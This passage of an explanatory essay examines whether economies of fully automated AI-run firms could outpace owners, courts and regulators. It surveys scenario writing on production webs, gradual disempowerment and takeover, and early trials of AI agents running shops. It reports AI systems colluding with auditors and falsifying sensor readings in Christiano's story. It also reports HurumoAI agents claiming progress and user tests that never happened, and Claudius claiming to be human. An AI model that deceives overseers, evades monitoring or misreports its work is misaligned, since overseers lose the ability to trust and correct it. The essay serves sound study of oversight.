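# How Fast an Economy of Fully Automated Firms Could Outrun Human Oversight

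## What counts as an automated firm, and what it means to outrun oversight

A fully automated firm is a company in which AI systems and machines handle all management, production and business dealings, whoever owns it. No large company works this way today. Companies already use AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, for some of their software work and everyday business. Some researchers have asked what would happen if companies in most industries became fully automated at roughly the same time.

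Their worry is about the combined effect of many firms, whereas the better-known worry is about a single AI system that escapes its makers. In their accounts, each firm might do more or less what its owners asked and profit from it. But the firms trade mainly with each other and grow faster than firms run by people, until owners, courts and regulators can't keep up. How seriously to take this depends a good deal on speed. As an illustration, a legislature would have a dozen or more terms in which to change course if the process took sixty years, but only one if it took five.

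### Who runs the firm and who owns it

People call very different companies "automated". In a firm that uses AI, people stay in charge, even when the AI makes individual decisions without their approval. In *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* (2025), Gayan Benedict, a former chief information officer of Australia's central bank, gives the examples of Amazon's supply chain software and Waymo's driverless cars, which both operate within ordinary corporate structures.

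In a firm run by AI but owned by people, software decides what to buy, what to charge and whom to deal with, and the owners could in principle switch it off. The AI company Anthropic tried this on a very small scale when it had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The trial lost money in its first month. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses it to introduce the legal problems that agents raise.

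A firm with no human in any role has no human owner. Benedict imagines companies whose owners hide behind a blockchain, a shared ledger that can record transactions without names, and, further in the future, companies that an AI system founds by itself. The first kind still has owners, though a regulator may be unable to distinguish it from a company with none. The closest existing legal form is the memberless company, which has no human owner or member and is controlled by software through its operating agreement.

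A "fully automated firm" is a company run by AIs, with no human workers or managers, whether it has human shareholders or no owner at all. Firms with human shareholders count because a shareholder doesn't necessarily oversee the company. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a company whose workers and managers are all AIs, many of them copies of one another that pool what they learn. The AI in charge would know nearly everything about the business, while the shareholders would know "roughly nothing", which according to the essay is what they know now. Patel gives only a 25% chance that this picture is roughly right, and the part about copying is speculative, but the point about shareholders depends on very little of it. Owners of a large company already see almost none of what happens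 inside, and they get by because the managers are people, whom a court can question and who sometimes talk to journalists.

### The production web

The phrase "production web" comes from Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He used it in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) for a network of automated companies that supply each other and need no input from outside. For example, a steelmaker could buy its ore, electricity, transport and buildings from automated companies that use its steel to build more mines, power stations and trucks, forming a closed loop. Nobody has to plan this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells the story with companies that are only looking for savings one department at a time. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes two competitive pressures behind the web: a firm gains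 by removing slow human steps from its own operations and by preferring trading partners that respond as fast as it does. The web can keep selling cheap goods to the public, but Critch and Russell argue that companies in a closed loop have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. That claim is open to doubt as long as human customers still bring in much of the revenue.

### Who watches a firm today, and how often

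Oversight of a firm is the ability of owners, directors, auditors, courts and regulators to see what it does, judge it and change it in time. Full automation removes the managers, the only people who oversee the business every day. The remaining overseers check on it only at intervals or respond after something happens.

Directors meet a handful of times a year, or more in a crisis. Boards of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, meet between two and nearly thirty times a year, according to the consultancy Korn Ferry's *Meeting Less, Talking More?* Shareholders meet once a year. In Delaware, the legal home of many big American companies, the penalty for skipping that meeting is mild. The Delaware Code allows a court to order a meeting once thirteen months have passed since the last one, but only if a stockholder or director applies. Anything the company did in the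 meantime remains valid, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Annual Stockholder Meetings* (2022).

Between meetings, shareholders depend on published accounts. Companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, file three quarterly reports and an annual one. Quarterly reports are due 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026), so something that happens on the first day of a quarter can stay out of the regular accounts for about 130 days. Companies must report certain important events separately as they occur, which shortens the wait for some news. Crowe, an accounting firm, explains in *Form 10-S* that outside accountants give the quarterly figures a review, which is a lighter check than an audit, so a full audit comes only once a year.

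These intervals may soon lengthen. The United States has required quarterly reporting since 1970, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026). In May 2026, the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) proposed letting companies report every six months instead. The 130 days would become about 220 for a company that chose to do so, although many will probably keep publishing quarterly figures, according to the Harvard forum's article. The rule was still a proposal in late November 2026. By then, the SEC had also proposed ending shareholders' federal right to put their own proposals on a company's ballot papers, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026). These rules cover only companies that report to the SEC, of which about 4,700 have shares listed on an exchange. A private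 company can usually keep its accounts from the public.

Lenders, courts and regulators oversee firms on less regular schedules. A bank sees what the loan contract entitles it to see, and has most influence when the loan falls due or the borrower breaks a term. A court waits for somebody to sue. Regulators inspect, investigate after complaints and occasionally write new rules. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that such intermittent monitoring does not equip regulators to oversee AI agents or step in when an agent misbehaves. New rules take the longest. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, more than six and a half years after the proposal.

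Regulators also assume, according to Benedict, that they can identify whoever made a decision, that they can hold that person to account, and that the matter falls within some jurisdiction. All three assumptions could fail for a firm with no human owner and no fixed location. If a fully automated firm has a registered office and a known shareholder, none of them fails outright and the regulator at least knows whom to contact, but there may be no one at that office who can explain what the firm has been doing.

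### The oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, supply a vocabulary for this. Their subject is narrower, namely AI companies that use AI to do their own research. An actor has oversight of that research, on their definition, to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it. They then separate three quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight the activity needs. Oversight capacity is how much the overseers could provide, given their expertise, staff and tools. Oversight achieved is how much they actually provide, which can fall short of capacity because checking costs money or because people neglect it. The oversight gap is

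oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Achieved oversight can't exceed capacity, so the gap between the oversight demanded and the oversight achieved is the sum of a shortage of ability (demand minus capacity) and a shortage of use (capacity minus achieved). The two need different remedies. More inspectors or better software will help with a shortage of ability but may do nothing if a company doesn't want to use the capacity it has.

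The idea applies fairly easily to firms. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a purchasing department signs 20 contracts a week that somebody ought to check. Its staff could check all 20 but check only 15, leaving a gap of 5 that comes entirely from unused capacity. The firm then automates purchasing and signs 2,000 such contracts a week. New software lets the same staff check 300, and they check 250. They now check more than sixteen times as many contracts, yet the gap has grown to 1,750, of which 1,700 are contracts they have no capacity to check.

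Automation could also make oversight easier. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems leave extensive logs, that constant monitoring is more acceptable for a program than for a human employee, and that AI tools could do some of the overseeing more cheaply than people. More capable systems might also make fewer errors than humans, which would reduce the demand for oversight. But they also note that automated firms could produce a large volume of work quickly, with results that are harder for people to understand, and lose the staff who knew the details from doing the job. They do not claim to know which effects are larger. They consider only changes in the demand for oversight, not how much is enough, because different parties would trade safety against cost differently. For companies, too, it is easier to say that the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight available is widening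 than to say how large it is.

Companies are in one respect harder to oversee than research labs. A lab has its own reasons to want errors found, whereas much of the demand for oversight of an ordinary business comes from outsiders, such as creditors, neighbours and customers, and its owners may be content with less. Some harm also results from the combined actions of many companies. A board could understand its own firm perfectly and still not know how forty automated suppliers were together affecting the price of electricity.

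### Losing sight and losing the power to stop

A widening gap can end in two different conditions. One is losing sight, when people can no longer follow what the firms do but could still stop them. In Critch's essay, the companies come to pay each other in purely digital currencies, the paper trail disappears, and auditors learn very little. A government could still shut a factory at that point, but it would not know which one to shut or why.

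Losing the power to stop is the stage at which halting the firms is impossible or would require more sacrifice than people will accept. The fossil fuel industry comes close. Critch and Russell observe that people built it and that it is now very difficult to shut down or even regulate, in part because oil companies have interfered with regulation. Dependence can also make firms hard to stop, even without lobbying. Critch and Russell mention ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and then have to defend the tree.

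Governments can lose the power to stop an industry they can still monitor, as with oil, whose output they have counted for generations. The order of events in Critch's story, where the auditors fail first, is therefore only one possibility. Better monitoring can restore a government's view of what firms are doing, but it can't give a city that depends on those firms another source of food. The point at which stopping them is no longer possible also shifts with how much hardship people will accept. A country at war will put up with shortages that would bring down its government in peacetime.

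### The timing test

Firms outrun oversight when the time that people need to detect a problem, decide what to do and act on the decision exceeds the time in which the situation becomes too costly to reverse:

detection + decision + action > time until reversal costs too much

Both sides count from the moment the firms' conduct first needs correcting.

Speed alone does not determine whether automated firms outrun oversight. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off American share prices within minutes, too quickly for any committee to meet. But people stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage, as Critch and Russell note, so the programs did not outrun their overseers in the sense of the test. A slow process can still fail the test. For example, an industry that takes forty years to become indispensable will outrun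 a political system that needs fifty to agree on replacing it.

Suppose a problem in a listed company first shows in its quarterly accounts, after about 130 days. The board and the regulator then take three months to decide on a remedy, which takes another six months to carry out (both figures are illustrative). The whole response takes about thirteen months. If the business and its automated suppliers double in size every ten years, they grow by about 8% in that time, and the remedy still roughly fits. If they double every year, they more than double in that time, and the remedy was designed for a much smaller network than the one the board now faces.

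The right-hand side of the test is harder to estimate. The people in Critch and Russell's story can barely perceive its turning point, and a real one might be no easier to spot before it had passed. The left-hand side depends on how many overseers must act. One capable overseer is enough to stop one firm, but stopping a network across many countries may need several governments to move together, and then the response is only as fast as the slowest of them. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, some governments pass laws that require human oversight of major business decisions, and others quickly offer tax incentives to attract the companies.

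Five steps determine how the two sides of the test compare. Spread is how fast full automation passes from firm to firm, and contracting is how fast automated firms find each other, agree terms and pay. Reinvestment turns their earnings into more factories, power plants and data centres, which determines how fast the network grows and how soon people depend on it. Legal delay is the time that company law and ownership add by requiring a human signature, vote or owner. Response, the left-hand side of the test, is the time people need to detect, decide and act, which depends partly on how much a human reviewer can check. Chan and colleagues warn that human and institutional responses may not speed up along with AI, though they say rapid progress could also spur policymakers to act.

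## The stories of an AI-run economy and the timetables they give

No economy of fully automated firms exists, so nobody has been able to measure how fast one moves. The available timetables come from stories, which lay out imagined steps in order, and from forecasts, which give dates and probabilities for a few of those steps. Both are weak evidence about speed. But anyone who describes the whole process has to decide which steps come first and which depend on others, and most of the disagreement about timing comes from those decisions.

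### Critch's slow versions

Critch tells the production web story in four versions, 1a to 1d, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, changing some details each time. Versions 1a, 1b and 1c are slow. Each begins on an unspecified day when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning.

In 1a, firms automate management first. Software companies turn the algorithm into an assistant that reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them, and even settle quarrels. Firms that are slow to adopt it become less competitive. The mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin trading with each other, along with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials,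 a site, some 3D printers and electricity. One firm then extends the assistant to engineering, including work on the assistant itself. "Within a few years", software and robots replace every human worker at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

Version 1b reverses the order. A coding assistant first replaces engineers and even some chief technology officers, and a firm later builds software that decides what to make next. The workers still lose their jobs within a few years.

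In version 1a the firms abandon the banks for being slow, but in version 1c some banks automate themselves and keep the business. Governments demand more detailed reports on what the firms spend and why. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose influence. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find they would have to fight a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

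The "few years" in which the workers go is the only duration in these three versions, and it covers just one step of the production web. Critch does not say when the story begins or how long any later step takes, from the boards' growing doubts, through the public's realisation that the firms are not serving them, to the exhaustion of farmland, drinking water and oxygen that ends the story.

### Does it matter who takes which step?

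Critch varied the details of the story to argue that they have little effect on the outcome. He calls the production web a "robust agent-agnostic process", which tends towards the same result whichever people, companies or machines carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives if the people at the front and back change places or someone wanders off and comes back. In the production web, competition to produce more drives the process. It favours faster producers, so it makes little difference whether a firm automates its managers or its engineers first, or whether banks automate or lose their customers to something already automated.

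If Critch is right, correcting or closing one company won't be enough, because another will take over its role. He favors reducing the competitive pressure, though he thinks work on individual AI systems is also necessary.

Critch writes that it does not matter how or when banks and governments fall behind, only that they eventually do, but the timing matters a great deal for oversight. The firms in 1a pay each other outside the banking system and leave auditors very little to examine. In 1c, banks still hold accounts and regulators still receive reports, so a regulator could notice trouble much sooner. Regulators in 1c don't use that advantage because countries compete to loosen their rules, which is plausible but is an assumption of the story. If a few large economies kept their rules and shut out firms that didn't comply, 1c might end differently from 1a.

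### The version that runs by the day

Version 1d is much faster and includes a timetable. On day 1 a fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency and gives away software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which in this story are automated brokers that search the web for deals other parties could profitably make, arrange them by email and take a cut.

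There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90 many of them can predict how human institutions, including the stock market, will behave. Some publish true but damaging information through anonymous news sites, which makes companies more willing to deal with the DAOs. By day 150 the DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company. They hire mining, construction and robotics firms, and building work starts within the first six months.

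In months 6 to 12, one rich DAO buys property companies and hires 100,000 carpenters. They work with robots in teams of ten and build 10,000 free houses a day. As more robots replace the carpenters, the rate rises to 100,000 a day. Some officials worry, but the DAOs seem to be doing good, so governments react more slowly than they would to a pandemic. Early in the second year, three DAOs begin to cover the Earth's surface with factories that build more factories.

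The overseers of the listed company in the earlier example needed about thirteen months to respond. Even if they had started on day 1, when nothing was visibly wrong, they would have finished about a month after the factories began copying themselves. Critch takes no position on how fast the events in the story could happen in reality.

### Checking the factories by arithmetic

Each factory in 1d takes about six hours to assemble and gives rise to five more every day until its resources run out. So one factory becomes six after a day and 36 after two. The story gives no size for them. Suppose, as an illustration, that each covers one hectare. The Earth has about 15 billion hectares of land, so the number of days *n* needed to cover it is given by

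6ⁿ = 15,000,000,000, and therefore n = ln(15,000,000,000) ÷ ln 6 ≈ 13.1

Thirteen days is an absurd result, and the assumed size of the factories doesn't explain it. If each one covered 100 hectares, they would need about ten and a half days. If instead each one ran out of resources and closed after a day, so that their number grew fivefold instead of sixfold, they would need about fourteen and a half days.

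The last day is the hardest to believe, because under sixfold daily growth five-sixths of the factories appear on that day. The builders would have to find, move and assemble the materials for about 12.5 billion hectares of industry in 24 hours. The calculation assumes that every site has ore, power and level ground, or that these can arrive from elsewhere at once. It also assumes that each factory can make every part of the next one, including its computer chips, that no copy is defective, and that nobody blocks a road or cuts a cable. In Critch's own account these events take months, which is far slower than his daily rate implies.

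His house building in 1d grows more slowly, increasing tenfold in at most six months. If factories multiplied tenfold every six months, a single factory would take about five years to become 15 billion. Nobody has built houses that way either, but replacing one of the story's growth rates with another changes the estimate from thirteen days to about five years.

Covering the land takes about thirteen rounds of copying, whatever the length of a round. If a factory needed a year to produce five more, the process would take thirteen years, and if it needed five years, the process would take sixty-five. The time needed to build and equip a factory therefore matters far more than how quickly the DAOs can bargain, and real factories take much longer than six hours to build.

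The factories must also be able to run without people, and whether they could is disputed. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee about when AI systems could keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thinks this is nearly imminent. Lee, of the publication Understanding AI, thinks it may never happen. They argue partly about robots and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that workers have but nobody has written down. If that knowledge is hard to replace, a production web could automate most of its work and still depend on people.

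### Critch's forecasts since 2021

Critch also predicted in July 2021 that at some point between 2030 and 2035 a technology company would become able to lead the world in essentially any industry after about a year of effort. In April 2022 he changed the range to between 2027 and 2033. The forecast is about ability, so a company that could take over steelmaking but chose not to would still count. Such a company would make a production web easier to assemble, since it could fill any missing link in the supply chain within a year or so.

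Critch (2024) gave his fullest timetable in October 2024, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He put an 80% chance on developers building artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as an AI system with the full range of human mental abilities, before the end of 2029. He described two ways AGI could lead to human extinction. He gave a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first AGI systems, mostly before 2030, and another 50% chance that they would keep control at first but gradually cede it as industries automated. He expected the handover to fall between 2030 and 2040 in four-fifths of those gradual cases, and the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

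The 50% is a share of all possible futures, including those in which an early AI system has already killed everyone. Among the 65% in which that doesn't happen, the gradual route accounts for about 77%, so Critch considers it the likely result of getting the first AGI systems under control.

He expects the handover to happen even if AI systems obey orders. Mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight, which he calls the machine economy, can keep going without human customers, while healthcare, farming, education and entertainment can't. He thinks that 1% to 10% of people will tolerate the machine economy growing at the expense of these other sectors, and that this minority will gain power as it does so. His evidence is a personal impression from conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, an unusual group, some of whom told him that humanity should be replaced. He doesn't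 show a calculation that leads to 2040, and he writes that he doesn't expect debate to change his forecast for AGI. His dates show what one well-informed person believes, but other forecasters can't check how he reached them.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI might lead to the death of all or nearly all humans and illustrates each with a short scenario. In the scenario where nobody intends this outcome, language models become the standard way to handle business correspondence in many sectors by 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. In 2030, fleets of robots join the workforce as legal persons and quickly become the main producers and consumers of goods. Solar panels and other infrastructure replace farms because they are more profitable, and most of the remaining people die within a few years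 of the world giving up agriculture.

In another of their scenarios, robots can do almost any human job by 2027, and by 2029 privately owned fleets mine and manufacture enough to keep building more robots. The scenario ends in a war between robotics companies and governments, so the companies don't outrun oversight unnoticed. Critch and Tsimerman present all of this as possible but give no probabilities. Their dates fit Critch's 2024 forecast, in which the handover starts around 2030, but he co-wrote both, so neither is independent support for the other.

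### The ascended economy

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described something very like the production web five years before Critch, in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on Slate Star Codex. He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business software, and each change is profitable. Then an automated investment fund buys the company, and its batteries now power trucks carrying raw materials to other automated companies instead of cars in which parents drive children to football.

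Alexander raised a difficulty that is mostly missing from Critch's slow versions. The first companies must sell to people, because nobody else has money, and the next ones must sell to those companies. A closed loop, such as a steelmaker that sells only to a maker of mining robots and buys only from it, would serve no human customer, so it's hard to see who would pay to set it up. He concluded that such a loop would probably have to form by accident, or through a long chain of suppliers in which each one drifts slightly from what its customer wanted. One of his readers, Graeme, added that such an economy could grow only as fast as people put AI in charge of things, which he considered a fairly firm limit on its speed.

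Alexander's essay gives two time spans, neither of them a forecast. He asks what an economy like this would become after "a few hundred years", and he guesses that it would not be so bad for the first couple of years. He didn't expect such an economy to develop, because he thought a laboratory would probably produce a superintelligent AI before anyone had time to build a whole economy around weaker systems.

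A decade later, Alexander gives more specific estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives even odds that it arrives by 2034. He gives a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than three years after that, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten. He gets to ten years partly by comparing AI with the personal computer, which took about twenty years to reach most jobs after it had become invaluable for them. But AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' revenue did at the same stage. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer delay, though he notes that it has held up Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years.

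Alexander gives the same odds for the time between AGI and a "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that this interval lasts more than fifty years. One way to reach the point of no return is for AI to control so much of government and the economy that people can no longer coordinate a change of course, which is close to losing the power to stop. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and the point of no return falls in the late 2030s or early 2040s. He admits that this last estimate only roughly combines his others, but he ties part of the timetable to technologies whose spread people have observed.

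### When people keep checking

In most of these stories the overseers are slow or distracted, but they work hard in one written in 2021 by Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). AI systems run factories, shipping and construction, and investors rush in because they can see huge solar farms going up. Before long nobody can judge a factory design by looking at it, so people judge by results. When a factory colludes with its auditors, the overseers correct the figures and penalise the AI. They also audit the auditors and install more cameras.

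In Christiano's story, people can still shut everything down for a while, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. They can no longer see what the firms are doing, and though they keep some power to stop them, each year they have stronger reasons not to use it. Eventually the AI systems that maintain the cameras and sensors disable them or falsify their readings, and people are either dead or powerless. Christiano guessed that the change from a slightly strange world to a completely transformed one would take between 3 and 30 years. He based the story on 3 years, which he found a bit fast. He thought a slower version would be much less dangerous because people would have time to solve the technical problems. He disagrees with Critch about how much competition can do by itself.

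Another story, told from 2041, looks back on a fairly successful shift to automated corporations. Office workers begin to consult AI every day in the middle and late 2020s, and managers reorganise work to make it easy to automate. The first corporation with no human workers appears in 2032, but it's mostly a gimmick. Slow adopters go bankrupt over the following years, and cheap general-purpose robots take over much of the remaining physical work in the late 2030s. By 2041 AI essentially runs most new companies. Nearly every country still requires human directors, though many directors leave the work to AI.

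Oversight struggles in this story but does not collapse. After scandals in 2036, the United States and the European Union make suppliers of AI services liable when their products help a company break the law. Regulators break up monopolies, and Estonia experiments with automated regulators. On average, the automated firms do less of the kind of harm that ends in court than the firms they replaced. The story is meant as one possibility, not a prediction, and it ends at a convenient point, just after a controversial study claims that technology is advancing ten times as fast as at the turn of the century. The law has kept up reasonably well in the nine years since the first automated corporation, but the story gives little reason to think it would keep up for the next nine.

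### Losing influence without a date

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process in general terms and gives no dates. Firms that insist on close human supervision lose to firms that don't. AI systems are easy to copy and retrain, so investors prefer businesses built on them, and people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear. People lose influence in two stages. In relative disempowerment, they may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't outbid machines for land, energy and materials, and they struggle to meet basic needs.

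They also explain why other institutions may not slow this down. A government might tax automated firms and share the money out, but if it lives on those taxes, it depends less on its citizens, much as some oil states do now, and has less reason to listen to them.

Two figures from their account could help measure how far the shift to an AI-run economy has gone. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century. Both shares would fall if firms came to trade mainly with each other. Wages are a less reliable warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay in the early years would not show that workers were keeping their place in the economy.

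*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Any timetable derived from them depends on that assumption. If progress stalled for ten years, firms could keep adopting existing systems, but some of the later steps would have to wait.

### Comparing the clocks

The durations can't be compared directly because they are counted from different events. In his fast version, Critch counts from the release of some software, Alexander counts from AGI, and Christiano counts from the moment the world becomes slightly strange. Allowing for this, most authors who give a timetable put the loss of control between a few years and a few decades after capable AI. Only version 1d takes about a year, because it assumes that construction is nearly instantaneous.

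The overlap between these stories is weaker evidence than it would be if the authors had worked separately. Critch cites Alexander's essay, Christiano published his story after reading Critch's, and Critch and Tsimerman list *Gradual Disempowerment* among their related works. The stories also share the assumption that AI will eventually be able to do nearly every job, including the physical ones. They are more useful for showing which step each author expects to be slowest, because evidence can test those expectations.

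| Story or forecast | First step | Stated duration | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions 1a to 1c in Critch's 2021 essay | Software automates management or engineering | "A few years" to replace the workers; the rest has no dates | Competition between firms |
| Version 1d in the same essay | Free bargaining software creates automated brokers | Deals with most major companies by day 150; self-copying factories in year two | Speed of deals, then of factory construction |
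| Critch's 2024 forecast | Developers build AGI, probably before 2030 | People cede control mostly in 2030–2040; last deaths in 2040–2050 | Automation of the industries that machines need |
| Unintended extinction in Critch and Tsimerman | Language models handle business correspondence by 2026 | Robots take over most work from 2030; most people die within a few years of the end of farming | Cheap robots and their legal rights |
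| Ascended economy, from Slate Star Codex | A firm replaces its staff and managers one at a time | None; "a few hundred years" is a thought experiment | Accidental formation of closed loops |
| Alexander's later forecast, from Astral Codex Ten | AI becomes able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Even odds of a point of no return within 10 years | Adoption, regulation and further AI progress |
| Christiano's 2021 story | AI runs factories, shipping and construction | 3 to 30 years | AI progress, regulation and military rivalry |
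| Kulveit and colleagues | Firms, states and individuals hand tasks to AI | None | Competition, reinforced by politics and culture |
| The history told from 2041 | Office workers consult AI every day | About 15 years until AI runs most new companies | Reorganisation of work, then cheap robots |

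## What AI-run businesses have managed so far

Since early 2025, a few people have given AI agents small businesses to run. None of these businesses is fully automated, because people still stock the shelves and sign the papers. Most of the trials come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests how AI agents behave when they have money to spend and little supervision.

### A fridge in an office

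The vending machine that Anthropic and Andon Labs set up in Anthropic's San Francisco office in spring 2025 was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs acted as its wholesaler and filled the fridge.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* lists Claudius's mistakes. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days. It also claimed to be a person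 wearing a blue blazer, and Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this.

Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that the business had mostly stopped losing money by December 2025, after switching to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It also had machines in New York and London. It's hard to say how much the newer models contributed, because customers had grown tired of haggling and Anthropic had made other changes. Anthropic let the agent see what it had paid for each item, gave it a web browser to compare suppliers, and required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. These checks were among the most effective changes.

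Anthropic gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash, to stop it from being so generous, but this did little good. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the boss approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. Any plan to have AI managers supervise AI staff could face this problem, at least if they are copies of each other.

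The *Wall Street Journal* then tried the system with people who had not grown tired of haggling. According to the reporter's account in Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel, and the business lost more than $1,000 in three weeks. One journalist exchanged over 140 messages with Claudius to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius announced that everything was free. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 after staff persuaded it that the console was for marketing, and then gave it away.

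### A shop and a café

Andon Labs moved on to a retail store in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found decorators, chose the stock (largely candles, books and games), interviewed applicants and hired two shop assistants. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

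The founders were right. After five months the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and sales were far below what the shop spent on running the AI model, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The true loss is probably larger. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, which leaves only $2,500 of the $40,000 spent to cover wages, stock and the decorators, so Andon Labs is presumably paying some of these bills from another account.

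It is unclear whether a better manager could have made the shop profitable, because nobody ran a second shop with a human manager for comparison. Luna calculated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Rent takes about $250 of that. The clerks earn $22 to $24 an hour, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), so one clerk for an eight-hour day adds roughly $180. Most of the cost is therefore rent and wages that a human manager would also face, and many human managers would struggle to cover them by selling candles.

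The café in Stockholm began with a little over $21,000 and an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini. *The barista is human* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that the café opened in mid-April and sold more than $5,700 of food and drink within weeks, but had less than $5,000 of its budget left, mostly because of set-up costs. Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the kitchen had no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) cites Andon Labs' report that the baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

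Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with a GPT model from OpenAI, after a loss that the software vendor ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* puts at $6,000. The café is still not profitable. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days in the autumn, and on many days the bill for the AI model equals or exceeds the takings. The café's main problem is a lack of customers. If a purchase averages $8, which is an illustrative figure, ten of them bring in $80, and a human manager would cost more than that.

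| Trial | AI model | Money and result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic office shop, spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money | Supplied and stocked it |
| Same shop, later in 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Few loss-making weeks by December | Approved purchases, made deliveries, sorted out disputes |
| *Wall Street Journal* office, from November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then a newer version | Lost over $1,000 in three weeks | Received and recorded all stock |
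| San Francisco shop, from April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000 down to $60,000 by September | Held the lease, employed the staff, served customers |
| Stockholm café, from April 2026 | Gemini, then GPT | Still unprofitable in November | Made and served the food and drink |

### A start-up staffed by agents

In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff tried automating an office business, which might be easier than automating a shop because it involves less physical work. He founded HurumoAI, a software start-up in which he was the only human and agents filled the other posts, including chief executive and head of technology. He described the results in *Wired* that November. The agents helped to produce a working prototype of a web app that wastes time online on its user's behalf, but they also reported user tests and other progress that had never happened. When Ratliff joked that their small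 talk about hiking sounded like a company outing, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning one, until they had used up the credit on his account.

Ratliff's agents could produce messages and documents all day, but he struggled to tell which ones described anything real. In a shop, somebody eventually opens the fridge and finds the wrong thing in it. The owner of a firm that deals only in information has fewer chances to discover mistakes this way, and a report of work that nobody did looks much like a report of real work.

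### Which failures are going away

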